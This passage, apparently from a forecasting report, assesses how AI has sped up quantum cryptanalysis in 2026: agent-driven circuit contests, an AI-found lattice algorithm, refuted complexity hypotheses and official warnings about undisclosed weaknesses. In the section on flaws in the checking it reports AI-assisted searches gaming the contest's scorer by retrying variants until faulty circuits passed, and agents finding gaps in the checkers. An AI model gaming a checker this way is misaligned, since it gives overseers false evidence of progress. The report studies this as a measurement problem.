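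Huang believes his team would have given up without AI, which suggests that AI was decisive for the project. A forecast, however, depends on what the whole field would have achieved without it. Mikhail Lukin, a Harvard physicist and founder of the rival company QuEra, told Quanta Magazine that the projections broadly matched what his group and others had estimated. If he is right, a similar design was probably coming anyway, and the AI search brought it forward by less than Huang's account implies. But Lukin has a commercial interest too, and unpublished estimates are hard to check.

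### Contests between AI agents

On 30 May the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened a public contest to reduce the computing resources needed for the step that Google's proof covers. More than 100 people took part with AI agents, language models that can write, run and revise code with little supervision. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes the first eight weeks. Each entry's score was its number of logical qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better. The contest did not specify an error rate or hardware speed, so its results do not include a physical qubit count or running time.

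| Circuit for the single step | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, version with fewer gates | up to 1,425 | up to 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Best entry on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same entry, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| Best later public entry | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |
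| doubleAI, August | 1,205 | 0.99 million | 1.20 billion |

By 26 July the score had fallen by 86 percent, or about sevenfold, to about half that of Google's circuit. As with the thousandfold claim, much of the drop comes from the starting point, which was 3.6 times worse than Google's circuit.

Even that halving overstates the improvement, because the contest supplied one of the two inputs as an ordinary known number, while the most efficient full attacks need both in quantum form. After Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to this harder task, its score was about a third lower than Google's. They still call the comparison informal because the accounting rules differ.

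This saving comes almost entirely from using fewer gates. The adapted circuit needs 1,162 logical qubits, against 1,175 in Google's smaller version, so the contest made the attack faster without making the computer much smaller. Some contestants tried to reduce the number of qubits instead, and reached 825 by the same date and 813 later. But the 825-qubit circuit needs 489 million gates for a single step, about 180 times as many as Google's smaller version.

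The participants credit AI mainly with labour. Long and colleagues report that agents were good at building, testing and refining circuits, while people chose the direction and supplied the main ideas. The most important design change came from earlier human research, and no contestant used it until Schrottenloher had published his version. The contest was only a few days old by then and had few participants, so this is weak evidence that agents couldn't have found it themselves. The best later public entry is stronger evidence that AI can contribute to design, because an agent-led process combined existing ideas into a structurally new design and cut the score by 16 percent.

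According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, Sreeram Kannan, founder of the related company EigenCloud, said that two students with AI agents had reproduced about 80 percent of Google's unpublished advance in a weekend. Rediscovering an unpublished result would be better evidence of AI's ability than refining a published one. But the announcement didn't define the 80 percent, and the contest's public record doesn't help confirm the claim because the contest started from a circuit far worse than Google's.

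In August the company doubleAI reported that its system, WarpSpeed, had reached a score of 1.20 billion. This was 20 percent below the July record and about 5 percent below the best later public entry. Like Google, doubleAI withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof. According to the newsletter Quantum Zeitgeist, the company said that the two researchers on the project lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and left the work to the AI. If the company's account is accurate, AI let non-specialists do leading work in a specialised field, which may matter more to a forecast than the size of this gain.

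### Flaws in the checking

An AI search for a lower score can find either a better circuit or a weakness in the scoring, and the contest produced examples of both. Its checking program tested each circuit on 9,024 inputs generated from the circuit's own description, so a trivial change to the description produced new inputs. Contestants could therefore try variants until a slightly faulty circuit passed or the average happened to come out lower. Long and colleagues found that 19 of 400 accepted changes were mainly this kind of retrying, and that about half of the changes they audited included some of it.

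They then retested a sample of 42 circuits, all on the same 50,000 inputs, and the large fall in the score remained. In a separate test on 100,000 inputs, the July record holder failed about 0.19 percent of the time. That is negligible for one step, but a full attack repeats the step about 28 times, so the combined failure rate is around 5 percent. Once they allowed for such failures, some of the smaller records shrank or became losses.

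WarpSpeed's agents also found gaps involving cryptography and software security in the contest's checking programs, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. Google's own proof had a similar problem. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a forged proof that passed the original checking program, but notes that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. Google has since repaired the program.

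The number of broken records is therefore a poor measure of progress. Forecasters should use a new record only after someone has retested the circuit on fresh inputs with a corrected checker, and even then they should give little weight to a lead of a few percent. The 5 percent gap between doubleAI and the best public entry is too small to rank the two with confidence.

### Small steps and occasional jumps

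Quantum Zeitgeist reports that by August the median improvement on the leaderboard over the previous month had fallen to about 0.05 percent. It would take about 450 improvements of that size to match the 20 percent that doubleAI gained at once.

Long and colleagues describe sharp drops followed by long plateaus from the start of the contest. The plateaus often ended when a different participant, sometimes a newcomer, tried another approach. Most of the 400 accepted changes were small trims, and only two replaced one algorithm with another. A forecaster who looked at the median change in July would have judged the search exhausted just before two double-digit gains.

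Measured against Google's score, however, progress slowed. The contestants' best circuit was twice as good as Google's by late July, and doubleAI's improved on that by a further factor of 1.25. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign that AI search was accelerating. Early gains may also have been unusually easy to find. Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers have published much less on quantum attacks against elliptic curves than on those against RSA, so attacks on RSA may be closer to their limit.

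Most of the remaining room for improvement is in speed. Cain and colleagues expect that better codes could roughly halve the size of their smallest machine, and that larger reductions would probably need new algorithms and more accurate hardware. They think the running time of their fast design could fall by more than a factor of ten. Further AI-assisted gains may therefore have more effect on which keys an attacker has time to break than on when a large enough computer exists.

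### Separating AI's share from human work

No published comparison shows how much of these gains would have happened without AI. Long and colleagues acknowledge that contestants chose their own tools and computing budgets, and that none were assigned to work without agents. The public record also leaves out most failed attempts, so it can't show how often an agent's ideas worked.

Publicity is a further complication. Gidney suggests that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem a hundredfold. Some of the contest's progress must come from having more people work on the problem, whatever tools they used.

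The closest human comparison is Schrottenloher's work. In two months, with hints from Google's papers, he matched an advance of a factor of two to three in each count. In the next two months, more than 100 people using AI agents improved on his result by about a third. Their smaller gain is weak evidence against AI, because they soon had his design to build on and savings become harder to find as a circuit improves. Many of them also knew far less about the subject than he did.

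In a fair test, teams of similar skill would get the same starting circuit, deadline and computing budget, and the organisers would choose at random which teams may use agents. They would record every attempt and score the results on hidden inputs. A simpler test for Oratomic's codes would be to repeat the search with a conventional optimisation program in place of the language model. If the program found equally good codes with the same computing budget, the result should be credited to automated search in general.

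Withheld results allow another kind of test. For two months in 2026, Google's proof showed that a better circuit existed, but the design was secret. Researchers could still recreate those conditions by asking a model trained before June 2026, without internet access, to match Google's totals. Giving the model Google's earlier papers would put it in roughly Schrottenloher's position.

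## The AI-found lattice algorithm of November 2026

The contests over elliptic-curve circuits made a known attack more efficient. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for the lattice problems that underlie the planned replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The algorithm doesn't weaken any system in use, so forecasters have to decide whether such a result should change a forecast date.

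### What Anthropic published

Unreleased Claude models produced the research, which fills four papers. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi obtained the main result just before publication and wrote that prompting Claude seemed to have been enough to find it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*. AI models also wrote formal versions of the proofs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that 132 main theorems were checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

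The main paper is about structured lattices. A structured lattice follows an algebraic rule that lets a short list of numbers stand in for a large table, which keeps keys small and computation fast. Unstructured lattices have no such rule and need larger keys. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, which are structured lattices made of blocks. The size of each block is called the degree (n), and the number of blocks is called the rank (k).

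The most practical attacks on these systems essentially ignore the structure, as Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Claude's algorithm exploits that structure, and if the rank stays fixed, its running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This quasi-polynomial growth is faster than that of any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential growth.

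An asymptotic result describes how the number of steps in an attack grows with n, but it leaves out constant factors. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2 to the power n/10 steps and a new one takes n to the power log₂ n. At n = 1,024 they are about equal, at 2¹⁰² and 2¹⁰⁰ steps. At n = 2,048 the old attack takes 2²⁰⁵ steps and the new one only 2¹²¹. But if the new attack's step count is also multiplied by a constant 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it becomes faster than the old one only when n passes about 12,000.

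Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The company said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). It still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

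### The review group's assessment

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the papers on the day they appeared. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Its members used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating its cost, and still found that, under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel used 2¹⁰⁰⁰ only to convey the scale, and its statement doesn't give the true cost. Press reports wrongly presented the 302-digit number as a calculated minimum.

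NIST intends the smallest ML-KEM setting to be at least as hard to break as a cipher whose 128-bit key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations to find by exhaustive search. The new attack would have to become more efficient by a factor of more than 2⁸⁵⁰ to match that search, which is itself far out of reach. The RSA estimates halved about every sixteen months on average, and at that pace 850 halvings would take more than 1,100 years.

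Trimming circuits, as the contestants did with elliptic curves, will not close such a gap. An improvement in the exponent could close it much faster, because cutting the exponent from 1,000 to a seventh of its size has the same effect as all 850 halvings. The pace of past small gains is therefore a poor guide to when a practical attack might arrive.

The algorithm performs so badly against the standards because its advantage appears as the degree n grows, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256. They reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises the rank, and the computation the attack needs grows steeply with rank. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could "no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he saw no imminent danger. Once he had the paper, he added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly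 on whether anyone can make the attack scale better with rank.

That detail supports the panel's advice to choose the highest security level an application can handle. The advice applies less well to a third scheme, FN-DSA, which Ryan lists among those whose security analysis the result could affect. FN-DSA raises its security by moving from degree 512 to 1,024, and the new algorithm gains as the degree increases. Both degrees are still much too small for the attack to be worthwhile, but an improved version could plausibly matter for FN-DSA before it matters for the other two schemes.

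Anthropic tested its method and concluded that the method could not become a real-world threat. CIRG is more cautious and thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. It leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break or only improve the growth rate further. NIST had made no statement as of 1 December.

The panel also recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because RSA and elliptic curves could be broken by a far smaller quantum computer than this attack needs. It encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Many current deployments pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. That pairing guards against an unexpected attack on ML-KEM by an ordinary computer but gives no real protection against the new algorithm, since a quantum computer able to run it could also break the curve. A useful partner would be a post-quantum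 scheme based on different mathematics, such as HQC, which NIST has picked as a backup.

### SIKE and the withdrawn claim of 2024

Two earlier events led to very different forecasts. In early July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that used maps between elliptic curves, to the fourth round of its competition. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys at the smallest proposed setting in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The attack worked at the sizes people planned to use and needed no quantum computer, so SIKE had already passed the threshold when the attack was published.

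SIKE's break had a theoretical forerunner. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the extra information systems of this type publish could be used to break some unusual variants. His method didn't work against the settings SIKE used, and for five years specialists could treat it as a curiosity. Castryck and Decru's attack then used the same kind of extra information. An impractical result can point to the part of a system that later fails, although we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

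In April 2024, Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. The claimed result was broader than Claude's because it also covered unstructured lattices. It would not have broken the main systems, but Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, thought that one further improvement could. The experts he consulted couldn't yet judge the algorithm, which had nine stages.

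On 18 April, eight days after the date on the paper, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step. In a note reproduced in Bruce Schneier's blog post *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), Chen wrote that he didn't know how to fix the bug and that the claim no longer held. The original claim had not surprised Schneier, because he thought researchers had analysed lattice systems too little to be confident in them, and the withdrawal didn't resolve that concern.

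Other claims have failed in the same way. In 2016 Lior Eldar and Peter Shor announced a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem, and Oded Regev found the mistake a day or so later. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three researchers soon proved that no repair to his argument could make the algorithm work.

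Three claims of this kind have failed and none has succeeded, so Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, gives the next one a one-in-five chance of being right. Until experts have checked the proof, forecasters should scale down any revision to their estimates in proportion to that chance. This doesn't apply to Anthropic's result, because it was checked in Lean, which would have rejected a proof with a bug like Chen's. The remaining uncertainty is about what the theorem means for real systems.

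Four months earlier, AI had found a more direct weakness in a lattice scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the AI system needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, after experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. One AI agent tried to dismiss the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The attack affects no production system, but it is a reason not to assume that AI will find only asymptotic attacks on structured lattices.

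### Moving the forecast

Claude's algorithm would lead to a practical break of ML-KEM only if someone found a version efficient enough at n = 256 and someone built a quantum computer able to run it. A forecaster who expects the first code-breaking quantum computer in 2035 therefore shouldn't expect this attack any sooner, however quickly the mathematics improves.

The result should therefore not change the near-term forecast, but it should raise the probability of a break in later decades. Those decades matter for messages that an adversary records today and that need to stay private for thirty years.

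The size of the increase depends on how often theoretical attacks never become practical. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster had given a practical quantum break of ML-KEM by 2050 a 5 percent chance, and that a theoretical attack like this one would have appeared by now in 60 percent of the futures with such a break and 20 percent of those without. Its appearance then triples the odds, which raises the forecast to about 14 percent. If such an attack would have appeared in 40 percent of the futures without a break, the forecast rises only to about 7 percent.

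Past cases give some support to both views. Regev's factoring method has not made RSA easier to break, while Gidney soon removed nearly all of the 2024 method's thousandfold penalty. But a factor of a thousand is only about 2¹⁰, and the lattice attack starts behind by a factor of more than 2⁸⁵⁰.

If AI models can produce theoretical attacks on many systems, including ones that will never be broken in practice, each new attack is weaker evidence that a practical break is coming. But the same models can also search for improvements, which makes a follow-up more likely and quicker. Nobody has measured either effect. For now, a modest increase in the long-term probability of a break seems right, with a larger increase if a new version of the attack reduces the computation needed at the standard settings by hundreds of powers of two.

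Forecasts for unstructured lattices should shift slightly in the opposite direction. Capable models looked for attacks on them, found none, and produced proofs that support their security. When NIST chose its standards, Aaronson asked why it didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The November papers strengthen the case for that tradeoff.

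### Hardness assumptions refuted in October

Researchers trusted lattice encryption because years of attempts to break it had failed. They trusted many assumptions in theoretical computer science for the same reason, and AI models refuted several of them in October 2026.

Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could improve the exponent in the textbook running time for 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm by Claude that improves both exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

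The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a bolder assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. The hypothesis held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October without human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

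| Problem | Growth that researchers assumed | Growth of the new algorithm | Size at which it starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | time halves at about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | time halves at about 2²⁰⁰⁰ points |
| 3-SAT (OpenAI's version) | exponential in n | slower than exponential | no gain below 2^131,071 variables and clauses |

The sizes for the first two problems are calculated from the exponents and ignore any overhead, so the real sizes are probably larger. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1 percent. The 3-SAT figure comes from *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, in which Szeider used the algorithm's own settings to work out how large an input must be before the algorithm stops trying every possibility. An input that large would not fit in a computer's memory. Szeider also checked the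 statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's.

Like these results, the lattice algorithm changes a growth rate without changing what can be computed in practice. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices for ordinary computers that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The running times of those attacks grow only slightly more slowly than exponentially, but the attacks show how quickly a result in pure theory can affect cryptography.

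### How much decades of failure are worth

Computer scientists had linked many problems to 3SUM and shortest paths by proving that a faster algorithm for one would give a faster algorithm for another. They used these links mainly as evidence that all the problems were hard. When Claude found its algorithm, the same links gave faster methods for many problems at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a success for their field, whose hypotheses "were made to be tested". It also shows how forecasters can overcount evidence, because ten linked assumptions that have each survived for decades may provide little more evidence than one.

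The 3SUM algorithm also shows how a long search can miss something within reach. It builds on work that Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982, so researchers had most of what they needed for about forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other tools and failed.

What researchers believe about a problem can reduce the effort they put into it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people probably made less progress on a conjecture, which an OpenAI model later disproved, because they believed it was true. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can become self-fulfilling, as experts and students spend less time on the problem. A problem that has gone unsolved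 for thirty years may therefore have received much less than thirty years of serious work.

A rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how the risk changes when AI adds to that work. Suppose an assumption has survived T years of attempts to break it, and the chance of it falling during the next t years' worth of attempts is t/(T + t). After thirty years, one more year at the old pace carries a risk of about 3 percent. If AI fits ten years' worth of attempts into that year, the risk is 25 percent. This crude rule treats AI as more of the same effort. Models that try approaches people had neglected would raise the risk further.

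That risk is of an assumption failing in some form, which takes much less than a practical break. The 3SUM hypothesis ruled out even a tiny improvement in the exponent, so a gain of 0.0008 was enough to refute it. An encryption standard has a security margin, and an attacker has to overcome all of it at a fixed parameter size. The October refutations are good evidence against treating an assumption as settled because experts have failed to disprove it, but much weaker evidence that ML-KEM will fail at the sizes people use.

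No one can calculate a failure rate from the published results, because AI companies announce the assumptions their models refute and seldom list the ones they fail to refute. Anthropic's unsuccessful search for attacks on unstructured lattices is a partial exception. Rumours of other, undisclosed weaknesses make the published results even harder to interpret. CIRG has asked the companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood it and how much effort they put into each.

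## The undisclosed weaknesses and the December 2026 warnings

In the week after the lattice papers appeared, US and British officials and two AI companies confirmed that researchers testing AI models had also found weaknesses in encryption now in use. The officials and companies are withholding the details, so a forecaster has to judge how serious the weaknesses are from what they have said and done.

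### From rumour to confirmation

Speculation about AI and encryption spread on the social network X in October, while AI companies were releasing their mathematical results. By November it had grown into a rumour that AI labs had broken RSA. The rumour had no named source, according to America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a web page whose editors track it.

Scott Aaronson gave the speculation much more weight on 25 November, when he wrote that some new algorithms would break systems in use and that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies had unpublished results in that area. He was far less sure what the results were. Two days later he narrowed the claim, saying he had specific information only about a theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any deployed system. He also rejected the rumour that a lab had a practical method for factoring large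 numbers, as EconoTimes reported in *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

The theoretical breakthrough was evidently the lattice algorithm, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Part of that secret had already leaked. Charles Hoskinson, who had received a briefing on it, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible wordings until one matched the fingerprint.

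For two days the lattice papers seemed to explain the whole affair. On 1 December the computer scientist Ben Recht complained of "irresponsible rumor mongering" in his blog post *Cryptopocalypse* (2026). The next day the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. It told the owners of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

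The agencies didn't make clear whether they meant the lattice work. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He said it concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source.

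| Party and date | Confirmed | Denied | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | AI companies made the discoveries; with quantum computing, they amount to a "significant threat" | nothing | which companies and which algorithms |
| Three US agencies, 2 December | the discoveries affect some cryptography in use | an immediate and widespread threat | which algorithms |
| UK's NCSC, 3 December | the discovery is new, valid and separate from the lattice papers | an immediate threat | which algorithms, who found the weakness, and whether quantum computers are involved |
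| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | each company found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | an immediate threat to the public, any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, and any link to the lattice papers | the affected systems, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

The two companies had still not said which cryptography was affected when Alspach (2026) reviewed their statement on 7 December in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*.

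Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets, or one that will affect everybody in five years. Whitehouse denied that there was any immediate threat, which rules out the first but not the second. He also said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", but that leaves open whether a government could.

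The companies say they found their weaknesses separately but don't say whether the weaknesses are the same. If they are, a third laboratory could probably find the weakness too, and secrecy will keep it hidden only for a while. If they are different, AI models have found at least two weaknesses within a few months. Either way, a forecaster should expect more discoveries of this kind.

### Scoring the rumour

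Aaronson was right that the companies had unpublished results on cryptography in use. Nobody has confirmed the stronger claim in his first post, that such results will break deployed systems, and the parties to the December statements didn't announce an attack on RSA. A well-connected person may know that a secret result exists without knowing what it is, so forecasters should judge claims that a result exists separately from claims about what it can do.

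On 29 November, America 2.0 rated the evidence for the rumoured break of RSA as "low" and listed what would change the rating, including a factoring algorithm that outside cryptographers had checked, a repeatable demonstration on a 2,048-bit key, and a statement from an AI lab that it had a result threatening deployed RSA. Read strictly, the December statements met none of these conditions. But the broader claim that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption in use went from rumour to confirmed in a week.

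Setting the conditions in advance stops a forecaster from bending them to fit the news. But a secret discovery can't meet conditions that require public proof. The "low" rating described the published evidence, so a reader who took it for a low probability would have been misled.

### Changed deadlines as evidence

The parties' actions are usually better evidence than their statements, which take little effort to make. An action is informative only if the party knows the secret and would probably have acted differently without it. Most recent changes to migration deadlines meet this test only in part.

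| Whose move to post-quantum cryptography | Earlier date | Date in December 2026 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | 2035 | "immediately accelerate", with no new end date in the announcement | 2 December 2026 |
| US federal agencies | 2035 | 2030 in one account; 2035 in another, with 2030 and 2031 for important systems | June 2026 |
| Google | 2030, the usual target | 2029 | March 2026 |
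| UK's highest-priority systems | end of 2030 | end of 2030 | no change |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | several years away | first half of 2027 | announced 5 December 2026 |

The federal deadline is weak evidence. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that the order gave agencies until 2035 to finish, but required high-value and high-impact systems to switch their encryption keys by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. The second account is more detailed, and the first may have applied the 2030 date too broadly. President Trump signed the order in June, and the companies date their discoveries only to "recent months", so officials may have known nothing about the weaknesses when they drafted it. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after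 private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google chose 2029 three months before Trump signed the order.

The NSA certainly knew about the discoveries when it issued its call in December, but it also had ordinary reasons to urge speed. It set its 2035 target in 2022, as Nextgov reported in *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and Otto notes that the advisory came 30 days before that rule takes effect.

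Devices that are slow to replace are another reason to act early, even against a distant threat. Many devices verify their software with a signature algorithm built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that owners may be unable to update it later. The buyer of a device that will stay in service for fifteen years therefore has to consider today an attack that becomes practical in fourteen. Recorded messages that must stay secret for a long time create the same problem. The agencies can therefore call for immediate action and deny an immediate threat without contradicting themselves, so the urgency of their call is weak evidence of when an attack will be possible.

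The NSA's technical guidance suggests that the emergency is limited. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency suggests that larger versions of some established algorithms may serve as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible. It would be unlikely to suggest this if it expected all of today's public-key encryption to fail within months. In the same guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several widely used methods, but this is at most weak evidence of an attack, because none of them is approved for national security systems and the agency doesn't describe any of them as broken or weakened.

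The companies' own migration is the best evidence in the table. Their researchers know what the weaknesses are, and finishing years early takes engineers away from other work. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their critical systems before the general deadline of mid-2027. Still, both are young companies with fairly modern software, so the change is probably easier for them than for a bank or a ministry. They also could hardly have kept to their old timetable while urging everyone else to hurry.

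Anthropic published the lattice papers two weeks after sharing drafts with outside experts. For the other weaknesses, the companies restricted access, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld even the dates. They presumably consider these weaknesses more dangerous than the lattice attack, which no foreseeable computer could run.

Britain's unchanged timetable is evidence in the other direction. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels and still kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. However, according to Martin, Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional".

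### Several statements, few independent witnesses

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the US guidance on the night of 2 December. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal" (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These companies, the three US agencies and the NCSC may not all count as separate confirmations.

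The parties behind the warnings are far from independent. Alspach notes that the US government consulted technology companies before it judged the threat. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and the British agency relied at least partly on the American one. Their agreement shows that they coordinated their message, which they would have done whether the weaknesses were serious or modest.

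A few hours after the US warning, four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each sent 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address, according to a news report that Tsai quotes. The owners may have known only what they had read in the news, so the transfers don't show that anyone had inside information.

### The case for calm

Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Sabin recalled that earlier rumours of AI breakthroughs against encryption had proved overblown. Otto reported that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne urged organisations with sensitive data to move faster but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

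All of this came before the companies' statement of 5 December, which established that the weaknesses exist but not whether anyone can use them. The lattice algorithm shows that a system can have a real mathematical weakness and still be far beyond any attacker's reach.

The parties may also have their own reasons to sound the alarm. The NSA has wanted this transition for years. It is also considering limits on AI-assisted cryptography research, according to a Reuters report cited in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Public concern about AI codebreaking would strengthen the case for such limits. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about a weakness it could exploit.

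The companies have an interest in the opposite policy. In their statement, they defend this kind of testing as good practice and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news also advertises the abilities of models they haven't released. Security vendors have a simpler motive, to sell their services, and they employ several of the experts who told Alspach that organisations should hurry.

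These motives make it more likely that the parties would have acted urgently even if the danger were small, and forecasters can account for that in their calculations. The statements could still be true. The companies' denials are specific, and cryptographers will be able to check them once the details are public, so a false denial would harm the company that made it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

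Suppose the question is whether a well-funded government will be able to use one of these weaknesses to read protected traffic before 2030. Every number in this example is invented.

A forecaster who knows only that the companies have found mathematical weaknesses might start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The companies then bring their migration forward to the first half of 2027. The forecaster thinks there was an 80 percent chance they would do this if the answer is yes, and a 20 percent chance if it is no, because caution, publicity or government pressure could lead them to the same decision. The move is four times as likely if the answer is yes, so the odds rise fourfold to 4 to 9, or 31 percent.

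The agencies' denial of an immediate and widespread threat should lower the estimate. The probability of such a denial might be 90 percent if the danger were small and 60 percent if it were real but a few years away. Multiplying the odds by 60/90 gives 8 to 27, or a probability of 23 percent.

The last piece of evidence is the NSA's call for immediate transition, which, taken alone, might be three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. But the agency and the companies were working together, so the call adds much less once the forecaster has counted the companies' decision. A factor of 1.25 brings the odds to 10 to 27, or a probability of 27 percent. Treating the call as independent evidence would have given 47 percent, with most of the increase coming from counting the same information twice.

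| Evidence | Probability if yes | Probability if no | Factor | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 10% |
| Companies move their migration to early 2027 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Agencies deny an immediate and widespread threat | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 23% |
| NSA calls for immediate transition, given the companies' decision | – | – | 1.25 | 27% |

The estimate depends heavily on the companies' other motives for hurrying. If the forecaster thinks the chance that they would have hurried without a serious danger is 50 percent instead of 20 percent, the final estimate falls from 27 to 13 percent. Although outsiders can't examine the mathematics, they can look at how these companies have behaved before and what the early migration costs them.

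The forecaster should also expect a large revision once the details come out. An estimate of 27 percent could reflect a one-in-four chance that the details will raise it to 80 percent and a three-in-four chance that they will lower it to about 9 percent. The average of the possible later estimates, weighted by probability, has to equal the present one. Someone who expects the details to raise the estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

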